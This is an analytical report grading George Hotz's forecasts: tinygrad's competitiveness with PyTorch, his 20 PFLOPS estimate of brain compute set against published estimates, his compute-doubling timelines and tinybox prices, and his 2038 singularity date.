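In May 2023 Hotz said tinygrad would "soon" be a serious competitor to PyTorch "in many places". In December 2025 he wrote that it "outperforms PyTorch on many workloads". That would be a large improvement, because in June 2023 he had said it was about five times slower on NVIDIA cards. But in the December post he didn't name the workloads or hardware, or give any times. Tinygrad already outperformed Qualcomm's own library on one phone chip in 2023, so it could beat PyTorch on many workloads without doing so on the NVIDIA cards where most people use PyTorch. He also didn't mention the company's own, stricter test for leaving alpha.

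The MLPerf entries don't settle whether tinygrad is faster than PyTorch. The improvement tiny corp reported in June 2026 was over AMD's kernel driver, and a framework can use a faster driver and still generate slower GPU kernels than PyTorch does. MLPerf times also depend so heavily on how an entrant sets up the training that the settings could easily hide a difference between two frameworks. In a division with looser rules, HPE cut its 405B run from 475 minutes to 50 on the same rack by shortening the warm-up at the start of training and changing how much data the model processed at each step.

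The entries are better evidence that tinygrad can move between chips. In two years the tiny corp, which had a staff of six by December 2025, went from a gaming card to a data-centre chip of a different design and also replaced the driver. Hotz expected this of a framework with few basic operations.

The code was still only 18,935 lines without tests, and Hotz expected it to end up at about 20,000. He called tinygrad 1,000 times smaller than the usual software for running a language model. That comparison counts everything the usual software depends on, including code for chips and features that tinygrad may not support. Still, six people can more easily understand and change a small program, and they would have had little hope of maintaining millions of lines.

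Researchers who use a framework every day need the next model they try to run without trouble, and an MLPerf entry can't show whether it will. Entrants know months ahead which model they will train, and the people who prepared the tiny corp's run also wrote the framework. A researcher who downloads a new model generally gets PyTorch code, which they or someone else must rewrite before tinygrad can run it. The tiny corp seems to accept this, because it ships the tinybox with both frameworks installed and tells owners to use whichever they like.

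Tinygrad's best-known user is openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. According to Hotz, tinygrad was already running openpilot's driving model in May 2023. This is demanding work because a car needs fast responses. But Hotz also founded comma.ai, so its use of tinygrad is weak evidence of how tinygrad does with people who have no connection to him.

MLPerf gives a rough measure of how widely tinygrad is used. In June 2026, 24 organisations entered, and only the tiny corp mentioned tinygrad in the descriptions that MLCommons published. Several others named PyTorch or tools built on it, such as NVIDIA's NeMo. This count probably understates tinygrad's popularity, because most entrants are server makers and cloud companies that follow the chip maker's instructions, and hobbyists don't enter. But the entrants also include owners of AMD machines, who were supposed to need tinygrad most.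 Vultr, a cloud company entering for the first time, trained three language models on AMD chips with ROCm, the software that Hotz had failed to get working before he started the company.

The PyTorch claim was *delivered late or changed*, and this is a generous grade. Tinygrad can now do PyTorch's job on several kinds of chip, including training a language model to the standard MLPerf sets, which is far more than it could do in May 2023. But it competes in only a few places, and the main evidence that it is faster is Hotz's own claim. Hotz also said "soon", but in December 2025, five years after he started tinygrad, he thought there were "probably 5 more years to go".

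## The 20 PFLOPS brain: Hotz's estimate and the independent ones

Hotz defined a "person of compute" as 20 PFLOPS, or 64 A100s. In April 2023 he wrote that this much hardware would fit in one rack and draw about 30 kilowatts. That is about 1,500 times the power a brain uses. He thought the unit would make sense for about ten years, while AI projects were still roughly human in scale.

Hotz applied his estimate to LLaMA. Meta's cluster of 2,048 A100s had a peak of 639 PFLOPS, equal to 32 people at 20 PFLOPS each. Training the largest model took about a million GPU-hours, or three weeks on the whole cluster, which Hotz called about two person-years. That is correct if a person-year includes every hour of the year, but at 2,000 working hours a year the total is eight person-years.

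It also assumes the chips ran at their peak speed. *George Hotz*, an undated profile by Walker, puts the training run at 6,329 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a petaflop sustained for a day). That works out to 149 TFLOPS per chip, or 48% of peak, and cuts the total to 0.87 person-years. This figure is fairer because the brain's 20 PFLOPS is meant to be the work it actually does. By Walker's comparison, a 30-year-old's brain has done 219,000 petaflop-days of computing at Hotz's rate, about 35 times as much as LLaMA's training run.

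### Where the number came from

Hotz gave no derivation in that post. A month later, announcing the tiny corp as geohot, he said he had written "various blog posts about this" but didn't repeat the sum. The figure exactly matches a calculation by the futurist Ray Kurzweil:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 operations a second = 2 × 10^16 FLOPS

Hotz probably got the 20 PFLOPS figure from Kurzweil. His blog is called "the singularity is nearer", which echoes Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and Walker calls 20 PFLOPS the "classic estimate" of brain compute. But Hotz credited nobody in either post, so the evidence is circumstantial.

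According to Walker, Hotz has also worked out a far lower estimate from the brain's energy use. He estimated that a brain's 20 watts can power 81 million neuron firings a second. If each firing reaches 1,000 other neurons and requires one multiplication and one addition at each, the total is 162 billion operations a second, or 162 GFLOPS. That is about 1/123,000 of 20 PFLOPS, and by this measure a single gaming card would equal hundreds of brains.

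Both calculations give each neuron 1,000 connections, so the gap comes almost entirely from how often the neurons act. In Kurzweil's sum, every neuron acts 200 times a second. In the energy sum, 81 million firings a second shared among 10^11 neurons mean each neuron fires about once every 20 minutes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who surveyed the neuroscience for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought a rate in between, 0.1 to 1 firings a second, was most plausible. At that rate, the energy sum would give 20 to 200 TFLOPS. The energy per firing was probably set too high. Dividing 20 watts by 81 million firings a second gives a quarter of a microjoule per firing, but at Carlsmith's rates a 20-watt brain would have less than a hundredth of that for each one.

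### Copying a brain or matching its work

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. Much of that range comes from people answering different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain (copying its workings in software) would take 10^18 FLOPS for a model of neurons and their spikes (the electrical pulses neurons send), 10^22 for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10^25 for one that also includes their metabolism.

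A computer may need much less power to do a brain's work than to simulate the brain. One commenter on AI Impacts' page pointed out that simulating a few thousand interacting molecules takes a powerful machine, even though the molecules compute almost nothing. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar narrow tasks, and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOPS, or 1 PFLOPS, exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

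In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith also asked how much compute would be enough to perform any mental task a person can. He consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on counting the signals that pass between cells. He reasoned that whatever happens inside a neuron affects behaviour only if it changes what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model can leave out the rest. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, the synapses together carry 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, and he thought learning would probably fit in the same range.

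Hotz's 2 × 10^16 is near the top of that range. Kurzweil's figure of 200 a second looks far too high as a firing rate, but the total can still be right. Carlsmith's method also gives 20 PFLOPS if we assume 10^15 synapses, a firing rate of one spike a second and 20 operations per spike.

Carlsmith checked the range against machine vision. In 2020 a good image classifier needed about 10^9 operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching human speed takes 10^10 FLOPS. Carlsmith guessed that the classifier would need 100 times as much computation to be as good as a person, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS. He called these inputs "very made-up", and more demanding guesses gave up to 3 × 10^17. A similar estimate from neural-network models of the retina gave 10^16 to 10^20.

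In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOPS is needed at under 10%. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs deep learning singularity*, estimated at least 10^21 FLOPS, one of the highest figures, by treating each neuron as a processor comparable to a whole convolutional network, the kind used to recognise images. He argued from this that a technological singularity this century was unlikely. Steven Byrnes replied in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021). He agreed that brain algorithms take a lot of compute to simulate, but in the later *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he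 called 10^14 FLOPS, which one RTX 4090 gaming card comes close to, "a very conservative upper bound" on what human-level AI would need.

The disagreement is about how much of what happens inside a neuron matters to the signals it sends. Carlsmith acknowledged that a 2020 neural-network model of a single neuron could also imply about 10^21 FLOPS for the whole brain. But such a model shows only one way of predicting when a neuron fires, and there may be another that needs much less compute. A better objection, to Byrnes's comparison with the gaming card, came from a commenter who noted that GPUs reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. A program that copied this pattern would run well below peak speed, so 10^14 useful operations a second might take much more than one card.

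AI Impacts came closest to Hotz's figure, using a completely different method. *Brain performance in TEPS* treated the brain as a network and counted how often signals cross its connections, a measure that engineers also apply to supercomputers. The eight supercomputers it compared had roughly 500 to 600 FLOPS for every crossing per second. If brains have the same ratio, they do between 9 and 337 PFLOPS. Hotz's 20 is in that range, but AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether the ratio holds for brains, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

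| Estimate | What the computer has to do | FLOPS | Compared with 20 PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's energy sum, via Walker | Match the brain's firings | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1/123,000 |
| Byrnes | Run human-level AI | At most 10^14 | 1/200 or less |
| Drexler | Match basic functional capacity | Below 10^15 | Under 1/20 |
| Carlsmith | Perform any mental task | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1/2,000 to 5 times |
| AI Impacts | Match the brain's communication | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 0.45 to 17 times |
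| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate the brain | 10^18 to 10^25 | 50 to 500 million times |
| Dettmers | Reproduce computation inside neurons | At least 10^21 | At least 50,000 times |

### Why nobody can settle it yet

According to Carlsmith, neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally, and they don't know enough about what groups of cells are doing to tell which details matter. So nobody can say whether a spike should count as one operation or a thousand.

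Physics sets only a loose upper limit. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary floating-point operations a second. But brains needn't compute with such operations, so Carlsmith didn't treat this as a strict limit. The conversion from bits to FLOPS is also easy to get wrong. *Structural Estimates of Human Computation*, a LessWrong post, took its conversion rate of 200,000 logical operations per FLOP from a data-centre GPU. The same writer's follow-up, *AI Timelines on the Precipice*, lists this among the errors to correct.

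Better instruments would not remove the problem of definition. Carlsmith compared it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would make a bridge that carries the same traffic, but the steel bridge does not contain that many bricks. Similarly, an AI that did everything a person can on 1 PFLOPS would prove that 1 PFLOPS is enough, but Hotz could still say the brain uses 20.

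FLOPS also don't measure memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step. The 64 A100s in a person of compute hold about 2.6 terabytes if they are the 40 GB version in Hotz's pitch deck.

The brain claim is therefore *not testable*. Twenty PFLOPS is a reasonable guess that falls within two of the independent ranges, but the estimates neither converge on it nor rule it out. It is probably too high as an estimate of how much compute a machine needs to do a person's work, which is the question that matters most to a computer company, and Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOPS is a twentieth of it.

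### Hotz's doublings

Hotz used the person of compute to forecast when computers would match all of humanity. At $250,000 per person, he wrote, the $100 billion cost of the International Space Station would buy the compute of 400,000 people, or "one Tampa", after the city in Florida. Humanity is 20,000 Tampas. He assumed that computing power doubles every two years, so a 20,000-fold increase would take log₂(20,000) = 14.3 doublings, or 28.6 years. He wrote 24 years, which is only enough time to reach about a fifth of humanity's compute.

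| Who would have a humanity of compute | Starting point in 2023 | Doublings needed | Years at two per doubling | Hotz's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project costing as much as the space station | 400,000 people | 14.3 | 29 | 24 |
| Google | 450 people | 24.1 | 48 | 44 |
| The owner of a cluster like LLaMA's | 32 people | 27.9 | 56 | 54 |
| The owner of a desktop | 1/400 of a person | 41.5 | 83 | 66 |

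All four of his figures are too short. The desktop figure is furthest off because 66 years is right for somebody who already owns a full person of compute, but Hotz put a 2023 desktop at 50 TFLOPS. He may have underestimated the desktop's speed, though. His list of gaming cards gives the RTX 4090 82.6 TFLOPS, which is a 32-bit figure, while the person of compute uses 16-bit speeds. At 16 bits, each 4090 in the green tinybox reaches about 165 TFLOPS, or 1/121 of a person.

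He based the two-year doubling on that list, which runs from 11.3 TFLOPS in 2016 to the 4090 in 2022. The speeds do double about every 2.1 years, although Hotz admitted that the 4090 "cheated a bit" by drawing so much power. NVIDIA's next flagship gaming card, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 with about 105 TFLOPS at 32 bits, well below the roughly 180 expected from the trend. One slow generation is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since the 2018 card on the list was only 26% faster than its predecessor and the following card caught up with the trend. But the doubling time from 2016 to 2025 was about 2.8 years, and at that pace the space-station project would take 40 years to get its humanity of compute.

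Prices are a more direct test, but Hotz gave several for 2023. The $250,000 was for a buyer "on a tight budget". A month later, the founding post gave a price of $1 million, or $100 an hour to rent. Hotz told Latent Space that comma.ai had spent about half a million dollars on a person and a half of compute, or $333,000 per person. The hosts calculated that 64 A100s alone would cost between $640,000 and $1 million.

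In October 2026, it took 26 of the cheapest tinyboxes to reach 20 PFLOPS, at a total of $286,000. If prices had halved every two years, the tight-budget price would have fallen to $74,000 and the $1 million price to about $306,000. The tight-budget price is the better comparison, because tinyboxes use gaming cards and the $1 million was for data-centre chips with fast links between them. Hotz was right only by the $1 million price. Even at CraftRigs' estimate of $7,000 in parts per tinybox, 20 PFLOPS would cost $182,000. The exabox would bring the cost to $200,000 if the tiny corp delivers it at the expected price.

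### The zettaflop and 2038

In January 2026 Hotz wrote about wanting to own a zettaflop (10^21 FLOPS). A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of his post (surprisetalk, *Will I ever own a zettaflop?*, 2026) quoted him as imagining "50,000 people working for you" and the power to "spend a human year in 10 minutes". Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives 20 PFLOPS per person, so he hadn't changed his estimate of the brain. In ten minutes, 50,000 people would also do 347 days of work, which is about a human year. At the 30 kilowatts per person he gave in 2023, they would draw 1.5 gigawatts.

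He also equated the zettaflop with "one million Claudes", or copies of Anthropic's AI model. That gives each copy 1 PFLOPS, so a person's 20 PFLOPS equals 20 copies. The commenter who quoted him doubted that a million Claudes would write a better novel than one. Another replied that they would have theirs record and organise their whole life, then build and test new ideas while they slept. They could both be right, because extra copies help most with work that can be divided up. Another commenter mentioned a "$30 million zettaflop", at which 20 PFLOPS would cost $600. To reach that, the October 2026 tinybox price would have to halve almost nine more times, which would take until about 2044 if each halving took two years.

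Hotz's best-known date, 2038, is earlier. In *A Person of Compute* he called it his "lifelong estimate" for what most people would consider the singularity. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes Kurzweil's description of the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. By Hotz's count, the desktop of 2023 was nine doublings short of a person, which points to 2041. He did not derive 2038 from those doublings, and liked it partly because many computers' clocks overflow that year. He has not always given that date. USENIX's *George Hotz*, a speaker biography for a 2016 conference, reported that he thought "we have about 19 years left on this planet", or until about 2035, though that sounds more like a prediction of humanity's end than of the singularity.

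Hotz (2026), in *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, still attributed AI's progress mostly to Moore's law. He also offered to bet everything he had against a sudden flash after which "everything just Changed". The bet doesn't rule out a gradual singularity, but he has never said how anyone would recognise one. It is *too early* to grade the 2038 date.
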